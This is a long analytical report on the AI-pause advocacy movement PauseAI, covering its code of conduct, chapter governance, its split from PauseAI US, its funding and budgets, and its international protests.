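Alongside the charter for chapters, PauseAI has a code of conduct for individuals, which applies at events, on online platforms and in every other PauseAI space. Da Rui and Fournes say every member signs it. The code bans harassment, threats, demeaning remarks, publishing someone's private information and singling people out for ridicule. Anyone can report a violation to a safeguarding contact, who can keep the people involved apart or suspend someone while investigating. Penalties range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban, and PauseAI can refer serious cases to the authorities.

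The code is weakest on complaints about the people in charge. PauseAI writes that an independent reporting route must always be available, and directs complaints about senior leaders or the safeguarding contact to an outside adviser or a contact on the board. But the code gives that person's name only as "to be confirmed". A volunteer with a complaint about a leader needs to know whom to contact, and PauseAI could easily add a name.

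PauseAI also treats it as a violation to argue with someone who has raised a concern, even if the original remark was a small misstep. The rule is meant to protect people who speak up, but taken literally, it would punish someone for calmly saying they had been misunderstood.

### How much control the centre needs

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement run entirely from the top has no grassroots legitimacy and costs a lot, while one run entirely from below is incoherent and easy to capture. They compare PauseAI to an octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms.

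Extinction Rebellion shows what can happen with too little control. Its principles let any group that accepted them act in its name. In October 2019, a few activists climbed onto London Underground trains during the morning rush hour, although many others in the movement had opposed the plan. Angry commuters dragged one activist off the roof of a train, and the whole movement had to answer for a climate protest that targeted electric public transport. Under PauseAI's rules, Global could at least say that such a group had broken an agreement and could no longer use the name.

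PauseAI's own record mostly supports local autonomy. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters delivered the most visible work of early 2026, including the London march and the conference in the European Parliament, and that most of the planning came before the new structure. They say the structure's effect on results is "not yet traceable". The reform may still have been necessary, since a structure that works for a few hundred volunteers can fail with several thousand. But the successes came from organizers with a lot of freedom, so Global should be careful about adding approvals that slow them down.

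Chapters can also correct one another without any threat from the centre. A technical AI safety researcher who commented on da Rui and Fournes's essay was pleased that the Australians steered conversations back to extinction. The researcher thought PauseAI's approach in Britain was quite different, and suggested that the Australians advise the British. One of the Australians asked a colleague who attends the federation's meetings to bring it up. One person's impression doesn't show that the British chapter had drifted, but having the chapters talk as equals seems a sensible way to find out.

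### The list of things that could go wrong

Da Rui and Fournes published a table of five ways in which the movement could fail. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| What could go wrong | Early sign | Safeguard | Can PauseAI undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think PauseAI wants only the West to pause | Others quote its material to argue for racing China | Ask only for a binding treaty; build a presence in Asia | Yes |
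| People see PauseAI as opposed to technology | Journalists or supporters describe it that way | A positive message; distance from general anti-AI feeling | Yes, but slowly |
| Outsiders capture the movement, or it drifts | Chapters depart from the core values | Charter, licence, code of conduct, press rules, approved materials | Yes, "by design" |
| Violent or illegal groups attach themselves to it | A group in or near PauseAI advocates violence | Peaceful messages; a public break with anyone who advocates violence | Only if it acts fast |
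| It draws money or attention from better work | Hard to see; perhaps a rising cost for each result | New sources of money; outside advisers; scaling back or merging | Yes |

Campaigners rarely publish such a list while asking for money, and the early signs make it more useful than a list of worries. But da Rui and Fournes do not say how strong a sign has to be before somebody acts, and their table does not show who decides. It is unclear, for example, whether it already counts as drift that so many new members in Australia care more about other complaints than about extinction.

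The claim that PauseAI can undo capture "by design" is too confident, because the design relies on the licence and on control of the accounts, and PauseAI did not yet fully control the accounts.

### Could someone else take over the movement?

One commenter relayed an objection from a group chat that a popular movement creates a lot of political will, which better-organized interests can then use for their own ends. The people in the chat cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 after years of public anger at the railways. Five years later Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish it. He thought it could help the railways by satisfying the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. On this view, a movement for a pause might similarly end up strengthening the largest AI companies, or stopping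 everyone except China, and quiet negotiation would be harder to hijack.

Others replied that quiet negotiators also want a regulator, and companies can capture that one too. To justify doing nothing, a critic would have to show that a captured regulator is worse than an unregulated race. The commenter agreed that the objection was a poor reason to give up, but thought the danger might still be greater for a public movement. Congress did give the railway commission power to set maximum rates in 1906, which makes that example less bleak, but this took nineteen years and PauseAI doesn't think it has that long.

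PauseAI accepted that good intentions were not enough and that it had to show its plan was robust. It said it was not building a "blob", its term for a mass of people who occasionally take a small action, or who share a grievance without a clear demand. Its example of a blob was Occupy Wall Street. It also said that many strong links between the centre and the chapters would leave outsiders no single point to attack. It added that it could hire and train people to be wary of industry, and that staying out of party politics would make it harder for one side to absorb the movement.

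These measures could help keep the movement independent, but they would do little for the independence of a future regulator, which depends much more on how the treaty is drafted. Under the charter, the executive team can discipline a chapter that a company or political party has taken over, but chapters have no formal way to discipline the executive team. On the danger of the executive team itself being taken over, PauseAI pointed to its current structure and the integrity of the people in charge, and conceded that there might be more to do. The current leaders may well deserve trust, but their integrity doesn't guarantee that of their successors.

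Dilution is a more immediate problem than a hostile takeover. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that PauseAI was copying the climate movement without having the scientific consensus that the climate movement has, and that many in PauseAI were therefore trying to unite everyone who opposed work on AI, from neo-Luddites to AI ethicists. Da Rui and Fournes want a broad movement, but they expect a fixed demand to hold it together.

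The lack of a member vote probably helps PauseAI keep to its mission. If half the members cared mainly about jobs or data centres, a vote might shift the campaign to those issues. The present structure prevents this, but it also makes it hard for members to correct leaders who are wrong about something else. One possible compromise would be to let chapters vote on who sits on the board, but not on the mission.

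### Non-violence and cutting ties

PauseAI treats non-violence as a hard rule, for moral and strategic reasons. Da Rui and Fournes promise to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence and never to ally with them. They think responding slowly to violence could catastrophically damage the movement's legitimacy, even if it came from a saboteur pretending to be a supporter.

The rule faced a serious test in April 2026. The suspect in an attack on Sam Altman's home had links to posts on PauseAI's Discord server, and *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported on the questions both groups faced afterward. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called the attacks on Altman and his home morally wrong and contrary to the organization's aims. Preventing such attacks is harder than condemning them. A charter binds chapters, and a ban can remove a known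 member, but neither does much about a stranger who joins a large chat server. For that, PauseAI needs moderators who notice worrying posts and know when to call the police.

In September 2025 Reichstadter, who had once led PauseAI's team for starting local groups, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and two other men did the same at Google DeepMind in London. PauseAI said it was not behind the strikes but had "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to take such action. The rule on violence did not apply, because the strikers threatened nobody else. But in 2026 da Rui and Fournes also ruled out alliances with groups whose tactics would undermine PauseAI's longer-term aims. This test is much vaguer and leaves the leaders to decide which radical allies are acceptable.

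Later in 2026 PauseAI stretched the idea of non-violence further when it stopped endorsing the leadership of PauseAI US. In passages quoted in the LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it still approved of pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". Several commenters who accepted the break objected to this reason. One called it absurd to treat such criticism as a kind of violence, since people have to judge one another's character to know whom to trust. PauseAI also needs the public to ask whether AI executives will keep their promises, which depends partly on their character.

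Others defended a narrower version of the rule. One suggested that organizations should state what they can verify, for example that a company made a safety commitment and later withdrew it, and let individuals judge the people responsible. Otherwise, one person's opinion of an executive can become an official position that thousands of supporters repeat. This rule would suit PauseAI, which could add it to its messaging guidance without mentioning violence. If PauseAI uses the same word for an insult and a firebomb, its promise to cut ties with violent people will be harder to understand.

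The break also showed that PauseAI Global has little power over an organization outside its charter. It could announce that it no longer endorsed the leaders of PauseAI US, but it could not make them give up the name.

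## Two organizations with one name: PauseAI Global and PauseAI US

PauseAI Global's charter has never applied to PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore built as a separate American organization. At first the two worked together and treated their separation as a formality. By September 2026 PauseAI Global was telling its supporters that it no longer endorsed Elmore's leadership, while many outsiders still thought the two were one organization.

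### How PauseAI US began

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work at a think tank. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she explains that after the open letter of March 2023 she saw a way to help that nobody was trying. She began as a lone organizer in Berkeley, California. *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, her early fundraising appeal, describes plans for letter-writing parties, reminders to call senators, and demonstrations. The demonstrations were meant to show politicians that their constituents cared, which would help them resist pressure from industry. Da Rui and Fournes later made much the same argument for PauseAI, so the two organizations did not split over whether to organize voters.

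Accounts differ on whether Elmore led the first PauseAI protest in the United States. Shapira credits her with it in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an interview from October 2026, but the San Francisco protest of May 2023 seems to have come before any of hers. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* mentions only two protests she had organized, both later that year. One was against Meta's practice of releasing its language models for anyone to download, and the other came just before the Bletchley Park summit.

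She was working with PauseAI's other leaders by that autumn. The EA Forum's *PauseAI* page credits her, Joseph Miller and Joep Meindertsma with jointly writing an invitation to an international PauseAI protest. The Inside View described her as running the "US front" of the movement.

Elmore's posts don't say when that front was incorporated as a separate organization, though PauseAI US filed a tax return for 2024. Until the end of that year, it raised money through Manifund, a fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that accepts donations for projects that don't yet have charitable status. On 12 December, Elmore (2024) announced in *AMA*, a question-and-answer post, that PauseAI US had received its own charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code.

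American donors can deduct gifts to such a charity from their taxable income, which would be a good reason to set one up even if everyone in the movement agreed. In return, the charity may not support election candidates and has to limit its lobbying. Under an optional test, a small charity can spend up to 20% of its budget on lobbying. If PauseAI US had chosen that test and spent everything it received in 2024, it could have spent about $58,000 on lobbying. Volunteers' unpaid time does not count towards the limit, so a charity can lobby more if constituents volunteer to visit Congress.

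### Three employees and many visits to Congress

PauseAI US had three employees in late 2024: Elmore, a director of operations and an organizing director. It also had three in mid-2026, and Elmore was still its executive director that October.

PauseAI US had revenue of $288,319 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* entry, which cites the tax return. One donor gave $90,000 through Manifund, equal to almost a third of that revenue. Elmore had been surprised to receive nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, after getting several smaller grants through it. She has also written that Open Philanthropy, another large funder, would not support PauseAI US "for political reasons". Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant for raising public awareness and involving communities. That grant is large for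 an organization of this size, equal to more than two-thirds of its 2024 revenue, so losing a single funder could mean losing an employee.

The staff mostly organize other people's work. On its donation page, PauseAI US describes workshops where its organizing director helped people write letters and emails, including to California legislators considering SB 1047. It also worked with representatives of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, who worried mainly about the use of actors' digital likenesses, and tried to interest them in existential risk. A more speculative project was a ballot initiative that would have asked Californians in 2026 to make AI developers strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

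At PauseCon in Washington in April 2026, participants made signs, heard from local groups, trained in lobbying, and then met congressional staff and protested at the Capitol. One participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, describes local organizers who recruited at festivals and others who kept going back to their representatives until they got an answer. Several participants planned to copy them. The writer found PauseAI US's strategy, including its commitment to nonviolence and its work for a treaty, more reasonable than expected. A newcomer who met the volunteers might have had trouble saying how their approach differed from PauseAI Global's.

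PauseAI US brought volunteers to Congress again in September, about four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Elmore told Shapira that offices suddenly wanted details. Some asked what legislation existed, so she expected her staff to spend less time teaching the basics and more helping with bills. Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI US, had a similar experience. Before Coxon's warning, congressional staff had told his group that a treaty was out of the question. Afterwards they asked how much money the American AI safety institute should get, and the volunteers said it should get more than the 85 million Britain was already spending.

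The two people who reported on these meetings wanted them to go well, and Coxon seems to have changed the mood more than the lobbying did. But the volunteers were there when staff had questions, which is the kind of readiness da Rui and Fournes want from a movement. The staff in Shapira's example did not ask for a treaty, but PauseAI US would still count the example as progress, because it expects most of its influence to come from making more moderate safety measures politically acceptable. PauseAI puts more emphasis on building an organized public that will hold out for a binding treaty.

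By late 2026 the two organizations compared as follows:

| | PauseAI Global | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Dutch foundation | American 501(c)(3) charity |
| Leadership | Maxime Fournes, chief executive, under a three-member board | Holly Elmore, founder and executive director |
| Staff | Three directors and some paid chapter directors | Three employees in mid-2026 |
| Territory | Groups in 17 countries, according to an October 2026 press report | United States |
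| Main activity | Supporting chapters and coordinating their campaigns | Organizing volunteers to lobby Congress; protests and media work |
| Funding | Under $600,000 in its first three years, by its own account | $288,319 in 2024; a $200,000 grant published in May 2026 |

### How the separation became a break

In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore called PauseAI the overarching name of the movement and her own organization "the official PauseAI of the United States". PauseAI took a similar view for a while. In a 2025 description of its history, it gave PauseAI US as an example of the national organizations in its network and listed the February 2024 protest at OpenAI in San Francisco among its milestones.

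In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI US as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". PauseAI US had been a separate legal entity for well over a year, and many chapters also have their own legal entities, so its legal status cannot be what changed. It seems more likely that relations had got worse.

PauseAI Global promised a fuller explanation, and the closest thing to it is a long email that Fournes sent to supporters in early September. A recipient posted it in the LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The email withdrew PauseAI's endorsement from the "current" leadership of PauseAI US and invited supporters in the United States to keep working with PauseAI. Fournes argued that a movement cannot win by vilifying the people it is trying to persuade to negotiate, or grow healthily through personal drama and shaming. The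 passages that commenters quoted are about Elmore's conduct and do not explain why the organizations were separate to begin with.

One commenter noticed that the email contained hardly any direct quotations from Elmore, which made the complaint hard to judge. Another thought PauseAI had little choice because a detailed list of her posts would have looked petty and personal. PauseAI instead stated a general principle, which was easier to publish but covered far more than PauseAI meant to condemn. Its claim that attacks on character conflict with nonviolence then drew much criticism that specific examples might have avoided.

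The email fits PauseAI's other public statements. After the attacks on Sam Altman and his home, PauseAI asked its community to be respectful and act in good faith. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* bans name-calling, although the code does not bind Elmore. But PauseAI also lists honesty and a refusal to sugarcoat its message among its values. A supporter who thinks an AI researcher is doing something terrible could cite that value to justify saying so.

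Elmore's reasons for staying separate have to be inferred from her defence of her methods. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic summarized four arguments from one of her posts: the danger is an emergency, people ignore polite criticism too easily, an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and public criticism brings in donations and recruits. Someone who accepts all four would see PauseAI's rules as a serious handicap.

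### What the shared name does

A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* doubted that the essay's opening disclaimer about PauseAI US would help, because people will credit each organization for the good things the other does. People will also blame each for the bad things the other does. In the LessWrong discussion, one person said they had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of what PauseAI US had done. Another said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach.

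The confusion can also hurt PauseAI US. Goldman's article on the attack on Altman's home named "Pause AI" in its headline and had a picture at the top of Elmore at a demonstration on Capitol Hill. But the Discord server in question belonged to PauseAI Global, and PauseAI US had its own.

Even careful record-keepers mix up the two. Longterm Wiki lists the American charity's revenue under "PauseAI", with a note that the money belongs to PauseAI US. The Effective Altruism Forum's database once linked Elmore to just "PauseAI", and she corrected the entry herself because it was ambiguous.

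People also attribute other groups' tactics to PauseAI, so better labels would not remove all the confusion. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a critic argued that blockading an AI company's office would only make protesters look like caricatures of doomsayers, but Stop AI uses that tactic and PauseAI does not.

Some commenters on LessWrong thought the name also cost PauseAI money, because large funders who disliked PauseAI US avoided anything associated with it. One blamed the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he said had refused to fund any advocacy, or anything it thought resembled a call for violence. If he is right about advocacy, PauseAI would not have received that money under another name either. Another commenter expected PauseAI US to run out of money instead, as donors reacted to its reputation.

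### Confronting people who join AI companies

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about existential risk, joined Anthropic and explained his decision in a long public post. He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a significant probability of destroying humanity's whole future. Elmore publicly condemned the decision and dismissed his reasoning. Her interviewer in *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, published on LessWrong, had at first thought Carlsmith deserved some understanding, but her response made the interviewer wonder whether that was too forgiving.

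The case for confronting him is easy to follow. If an engineer believed that a chemical plant had a significant chance of killing everyone in the city and went to work there anyway, few people would accept a thoughtful essay as sufficient justification. Elmore draws a general rule from this: "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." AI companies recruit many safety researchers from a fairly small community, and those researchers presumably care what their friends think. If joining a frontier company meant losing that community's respect, some would turn the job down. Shapira, who defended Elmore in the LessWrong discussion, pointed out that the public still sees AI researchers mainly as a technological and academic elite. He thought that somebody had to say harsh things before others would feel free to do so.

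Many people do safety work inside AI companies because they think it makes a catastrophe less likely. One commenter who disagreed with Elmore thought such a job could be reasonable for someone who worked almost entirely on safety or had publicly committed to using their influence to promote it. Whether these people are helping is a factual question, and their critics may be wrong about it. Shapira himself thought Elmore sometimes judged people without giving enough reasons to persuade a neutral reader.

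Another objection is that a campaign for a pause needs these researchers. They can write papers that PauseAI shows to politicians, or resign and speak out, as Coxon did. Coxon's resignation and public statements influenced Congress more than years of leaflets had. Researchers who expect contempt from the movement will be slower to do either.

This objection is strongest against Elmore's call for trials. In a blog post she imagined a disaster that finally persuaded the world to pause, and asked what should happen to those responsible. She compared them with the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg, who had also argued that no existing law forbade what they did. One commenter called this a demand for indirect state violence. That goes too far, as another replied, because societies hold trials so that people don't take revenge themselves. But the second commenter would have asked for prosecution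 under existing laws against reckless endangerment, which avoids the Nuremberg comparison. A third pointed out that people fight hardest when they have no way out. A company employee who hopes to leave quietly and help the campaign has little reason to do so if the campaign plans to prosecute them anyway.

Elmore has also criticized people who have never worked for an AI company. One person who works in AI safety said that Elmore keeps attacking him personally, including over a tweet he meant as a joke. Someone else also took the tweet seriously. Confrontation meant to deter people from joining AI companies does little good if it drives away someone working against the same danger.

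Neither side has much evidence about results. Elmore's post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* shows that her quarrel with effective altruists, who supplied many of PauseAI's first supporters, is about more than tone. She spent a great deal of time answering their questions during a vote on how to distribute donations. She ranked well but got none of the vote's money, though some people who read the discussion donated separately. She concluded that trying to convince effective altruists was no longer worth her time. She also expects effective altruism, if it survives, to split into camps that support and oppose the AI industry. If she is right, she has less goodwill to lose than her critics think.

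Some of her defenders cite the "radical flank effect", in which a harsh group makes a moderate one look more acceptable. One of them claimed that most scholars of social movements believe in it but admitted to not having read their work. The effect has some support from online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, which Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022. Radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. This can only happen if people notice that there are two groups, so even if Elmore's approach could help PauseAI in this way, sharing a name with her organization would probably remove most of the benefit.

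### Who could change what

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the LessWrong discussion that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to sever ties with PauseAI US, and would probably change his organization's name to do it. PauseAI Global could change its name without anyone else's agreement, but chapters in many countries would have to replace their banners, websites and accounts, and explain to journalists and politicians who they were. One commenter also worried that leaving the name to PauseAI US would reward what PauseAI saw as bad behaviour. That seems a poor reason to keep a name that does harm, but the work required of the chapters is a good reason to hesitate. The CeSIA commenter who doubted that "PauseAI" was a good name in any case might see a new name as a solution to both problems.

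PauseAI US could give up the name instead. One commenter suggested that a funder offer Elmore money to hand the American name to PauseAI and start an organization with a sharper name and mission, on the condition that she become slightly more cautious about criticizing people. Both approaches would survive, and people would know from the names what to expect. But Elmore has spent years making PauseAI US known to congressional offices, and would be right to ask for a lot in return. The condition would also be hard to enforce, since the two sides would have to agree on what "slightly more cautious" meant.

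A smaller change would be for Elmore to publish her judgements of individuals only under her own name, and for PauseAI US to comment only on what companies have done. She seems unlikely to accept this, since according to a commenter she regards her personal criticism as representing the organization's views, on the principle that "the founder is the startup".

PauseAI Global could also start its own American chapter. PauseAI's *Legal information* page gives the foundation's goal as mitigating the most catastrophic risks of AI and sets no limit on where it works, and the September email had already invited Americans to stay involved. But two organizations called PauseAI would then recruit in the same cities and seek meetings with the same members of Congress, which would make the present problem worse. PauseAI Global would at least need to give the chapter a different name.

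Both organizations could reduce the confusion between them immediately, without any agreement about Elmore. In her October interview she gave her organization's full name and web address "so nobody get confused", and pointed out that other countries had their own PauseAIs. PauseAI Global manages the movement's main website and social media accounts, so it could put an equally clear notice where Americans sign up and make sure it no longer lists her among its chapter leaders. The two could also forward misdirected applications to each other within a few days, which would have helped the would-be local founder who waited more than a month for an answer from the wrong PauseAI.

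## Paying for it: donations, grants and unpaid work

PauseAI Global spent little in its first two years because it paid almost nobody. After a large grant in September 2025 it began hiring, and by June 2026 it had a salaried executive team and enough money for about four more months.

### How much money there has been

In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000. That averages at most about $16,000 a month over the 37 months since the first protests, for a movement in more than 15 countries. The monthly figure must have been much lower at first and higher once it had salaries to pay.

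The $600,000 total is hard to check because "budget" could mean the money PauseAI raised or the money it spent. It is also unclear whose money the figure includes. Da Rui and Fournes write that everything in their essay was done on that budget, but the essay covers the French chapter's work, which has its own income, and the Brussels PauseCon, which the volunteer Didier Coeurnelle funded. If the $600,000 is only PauseAI Global's money, the movement as a whole has had more.

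Published accounts would answer some of these questions. The foundation was set up on 13 February 2024 and has had Dutch charity status since that day. PauseAI says on its legal information page that the first accounting period ran until the end of 2025, and promises an annual report within six months, so by the end of June 2026. The page does not link to a report. Even a complete report would not cover the nine months before the foundation existed or the first half of 2026, when PauseAI Global was paying its new executive team.

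An undated roadmap shows part of PauseAI's earlier finances. It must date from before September 2025, because PauseAI was still hoping to hire an organizing director, a post it had filled by then. At the time of the roadmap, PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank, had given more than €40,000 to volunteers' projects, and described almost everyone working on PauseAI as a volunteer. These sums are consistent with a total below $600,000 but are too incomplete to confirm it.

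### The donors and what depends on them

PauseAI's September 2025 grant came from the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter had made "pause" a slogan. PauseAI called the grant a "significant boost" but did not announce the amount. It was meant to pay for the four jobs PauseAI advertised alongside it, and much of the change from a volunteer network to a professional organization therefore depended on it. The Future of Life Institute has also funded PauseAI US, so the two organizations share an important donor even though they have fallen out.

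Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". Their wording suggests that small donations cover only a small part of the costs. Relying on one institution is risky for a campaign group, because the donor may change its priorities or come to prefer another way of influencing governments. Fournes put the institute's 2024 spending at $17 million, and funding PauseAI Global's most basic budget for a year would take less than 2% of that.

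Coeurnelle's gift paid only for one conference. PauseAI's roadmap also lists a grant of $10,000 a month in free search advertising from Google, whose AI laboratory PauseAI UK has protested against. Google gives such grants to many charities. They can bring in sign-ups but can't be spent on salaries.

Individuals can give by bank transfer or PayPal, or buy something from PauseAI's merchandise store. Dutch charity status makes donations tax-deductible in the Netherlands, but this does not help most donors elsewhere. In the discussion under da Rui and Fournes's essay, one American said he had considered PauseAI US, an American charity, because most of the money he wanted to donate was in a donor-advised fund. Donors get a tax deduction when they pay into such a fund, and later recommend which charities should receive the money. PauseAI Global could probably receive such money through an intermediary,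 but that takes more effort and usually a fee.

The shared name also puts off some donors. Another commenter, whom Elmore had repeatedly criticized in public, wrote that he would not donate to PauseAI Global while it shared a name with her organization and did not describe how closely the two had once been linked.

### What the money buys

Most of the core budget goes toward paying people. PauseAI Global pays its three directors and has also employed organizers in several countries. It is not allowed to pay its board members, who can only claim expenses. Its other main costs are PauseCon, software for tracking volunteers and contacts, and grants to volunteers.

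These "microgrants" are typically below €2,000 and go to a specific project. PauseAI's examples include hiring a venue, making a video, running a survey to test messages and writing a newspaper article. At that size, the €40,000 in the roadmap would have paid for at least twenty projects, and probably many more. Such grants suit a volunteer movement because a group can hold an event without first setting up a legal entity or learning to write a long application, but they do not cover an organizer's living costs.

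In December 2025, PauseAI ran a campaign to raise €21,000 for stipends for at least ten volunteers in 2026, with other donors promising to match the gifts. Even if matching doubled the total to €42,000, ten volunteers would get €4,200 each, or €350 a month. That might let someone work one day less each week, but it would not be enough to live on in western Europe.

### Work that nobody pays for

The $600,000 that PauseAI says it had available to spend between 2023 and mid-2026 does not include the value of unpaid work. Fournes is the clearest example. He spent about six months looking for the most useful thing he could do about AI risk, then worked at PauseAI for two years without pay. At €50,000 a year, a low salary for someone with his experience, those two years would have cost €100,000, close to a fifth of PauseAI's total.

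The German volunteer who launches local groups also works full time, as does the software developer who quit his job after PauseCon Brussels. By the time of the roadmap, more than ten volunteers had written code for the website. PauseAI Australia had seven regular volunteers, who together worked about 40 hours a week.

Da Rui and Fournes present the small budget as evidence of efficiency and of how neglected the work is. It is evidence that PauseAI can do a lot with little cash, but donors can't work out what the next $100,000 will achieve by dividing past results by past spending, because much of the work was unpaid. If new money mainly pays people for work they used to do for free, each result will cost more, although the work may also become more reliable. Comparing results with spending would be fairer if PauseAI also recorded unpaid hours.

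Relying on unpaid work also limits who can lead. Someone with children and an ordinary wage usually can't spend two years building a chapter the way someone with savings from a career in finance or software can. The software developer, who described himself as not rich, was an exception, but it is unclear how long he can continue.

### Three budgets for the next year

In their mid-2026 appeal, da Rui and Fournes set out what PauseAI Global would do with three different annual budgets:

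| Annual budget | Staff | PauseCon | Chapters and campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team | Two a year, at their present size | Current operations continue |
| About $1 million | Adds directors for operations, policy and fundraising, and two regional organizers | Grows with the movement | Meaningful seed money for new chapters, especially in Asia, and support for existing ones |
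| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers, senior public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, a content team and a chief of staff | Much larger events | About ten times as much money for chapters; first paid campaigns |

The lowest budget, called "survival", is $25,000 a month, about 50% more than PauseAI's monthly average since 2023. The old roadmap had no equivalent. In its scenario without new funding, PauseAI expected to hire an organizing director from its €90,000 and carry on, because it owed almost nobody a salary. A network of volunteers can be short of money for years without closing. Hiring professionals gave PauseAI people who could answer journalists during working hours, but it also created costs that PauseAI has to pay every month.

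The step to $1 million seems the easiest to justify. It would pay for a policy director, a post that the roadmap's €600,000 scenario had included and PauseAI still lacked. A fundraiser could reduce the dependence on one large donor, and regional organizers could help take in new volunteers. If the five new employees cost an average of $80,000, they would use $400,000 of the extra $700,000, leaving $300,000 for larger conferences, new chapters and everything else. That is enough to start several chapters, but not to pay a director in each.

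The largest budget is riskier. PauseAI would have to hire many people quickly, and the chief of staff would have to make sure the organization "doesn't break" as it grew. PauseAI would also start buying advertising to reach particular communities. It has little experience with paid campaigns, so it would make sense to test a few cheaply before committing a large share of $3.5 million.

Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large, aligned and effective movement in less than two years. Ten times its average spending so far would be just under $2 million a year, between the second and third budgets. He doesn't say how many members or votes in parliament would count as success, so a donor would find it hard to tell afterwards whether he was right. PauseAI's newsletter reported in September 2025 that AI lobbyists planned to spend over $100 million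 on fighting regulation, almost thirty times the largest of these budgets.

### How chapters pay their way

As part of its federal structure, PauseAI Global wants national chapters to become separate legal entities that raise their own money. The French chapter has got furthest. Da Rui and Fournes call it the first self-sustaining chapter, with more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff.

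Membership fees alone probably don't pay for the staff. If a hundred members gave €10 a month, the chapter would collect €12,000 a year, roughly half the cost of one full-time employee on the French minimum wage. Either the members pay much more than that or the chapter has other donors. The fees are still valuable because they arrive every month and losing any one member wouldn't endanger the chapter. PauseAI Global would need 2,500 people paying $10 a month to cover its survival budget.

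The British chapter had a harder time. It costs about £100,000 a year to run, and until 2026 PauseAI Global paid for all of it. The chapter had been a division of PauseAI Global, so it had not built up its own donors. When PauseAI Global said it could pay only until the end of June 2026, the chapter had to look for money quickly.

An early appeal raised about £5,000. In a later appeal on the fundraising platform Manifund, PauseAI UK reported that individuals had given around £13,000 over two months and that it had enough money for about three more months at its lowest level of spending. If individuals kept giving at that rate, their donations would cover almost four-fifths of its usual costs. They may not, since the people who answer a first emergency appeal tend to be friends and committed supporters, who can't give as much every few months.

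PauseAI Global made the transition harder by cutting off central funding just as it launched its own appeal. Da Rui, the British chapter's deputy director, co-wrote that appeal, and the chapter and PauseAI Global were both asking people concerned about AI risk for money in the same few months. A chapter that knew a year ahead when its grant would end could first recruit monthly donors, as France did. But PauseAI Global could hardly give that much notice when it didn't know whether it would have money itself.

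The Australian chapter paid no salaries. It was self-funded and had received no grants when it asked donors to pay for two volunteers, or ideally three, to attend PauseCon. In return it promised a training session for all Australian volunteers within four weeks of the conference and at least ten meetings with members of parliament over the following six months. Donors can easily check whether the chapter has kept these promises. But seven volunteers with a few spare hours each will struggle to do what the British chapter did in Westminster with paid organizers.

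### The October deadline

Da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI Global would run out of money in October 2026. If it was spending at the survival rate when they wrote, it had about $100,000 left. There seems to be no public account from October or November of how much more it raised, if any, or whether it had to lay anyone off.

There is only indirect evidence of what happened to PauseAI Global's finances. PauseAI still held its London conference in early September, and sign-ups rose sharply that month, which may have brought donations. The French chapter's march on 14 November is weak evidence because that chapter funds itself. On 25 November Gates described grassroots AI safety groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field and wrote that new money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Gates was describing these groups as a whole, so PauseAI's own situation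 may have been different. Gates also founded one such group and is therefore not a neutral observer.

If the money had run out, PauseAI Global would not have had to close. Its board is unpaid, and volunteers ran most of the movement before 2025. The groups in France and Australia could have carried on much as before. Newer chapters would have lost more, since they rely on PauseAI Global for small grants, training and answers to their questions. Any chapter director it paid would have needed another source of income.

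A commenter on the June appeal asked how PauseAI was explaining the deadline to its volunteers. The commenter wrote that people who put a lot of time into organizing would presumably want to know whether the central infrastructure they relied on would still exist in six months. They had good reason to want to know, because some had already given up their jobs.

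## Running one campaign in many countries, alone and with partners

PauseAI's first international protests cost almost nothing. Volunteers in several countries agreed on a date and a list of demands, then protested with placards. By 2026 the chapters also shared an email tool, a petition and campaign themes. By then the British and French chapters had also marched with groups with different aims.

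### Ten cities on one day

PauseAI has tended to plan its international campaigns around AI summits. PauseAI says its original aim was to persuade one government to host a summit. After the Bletchley Park summit, each new one gave volunteers a common date and journalists a reason to be interested.

Shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, La Tribune reported on the protest in Paris and named nine other cities with protests that day: London, Berlin, Rome, The Hague, Stockholm, Oslo, Sydney, New York and San Francisco. That makes ten cities in nine countries, while PauseAI counts thirteen countries. The newspaper may have missed some small protests, or PauseAI may have included protests on other days, so nine countries is the safer figure for a single day.

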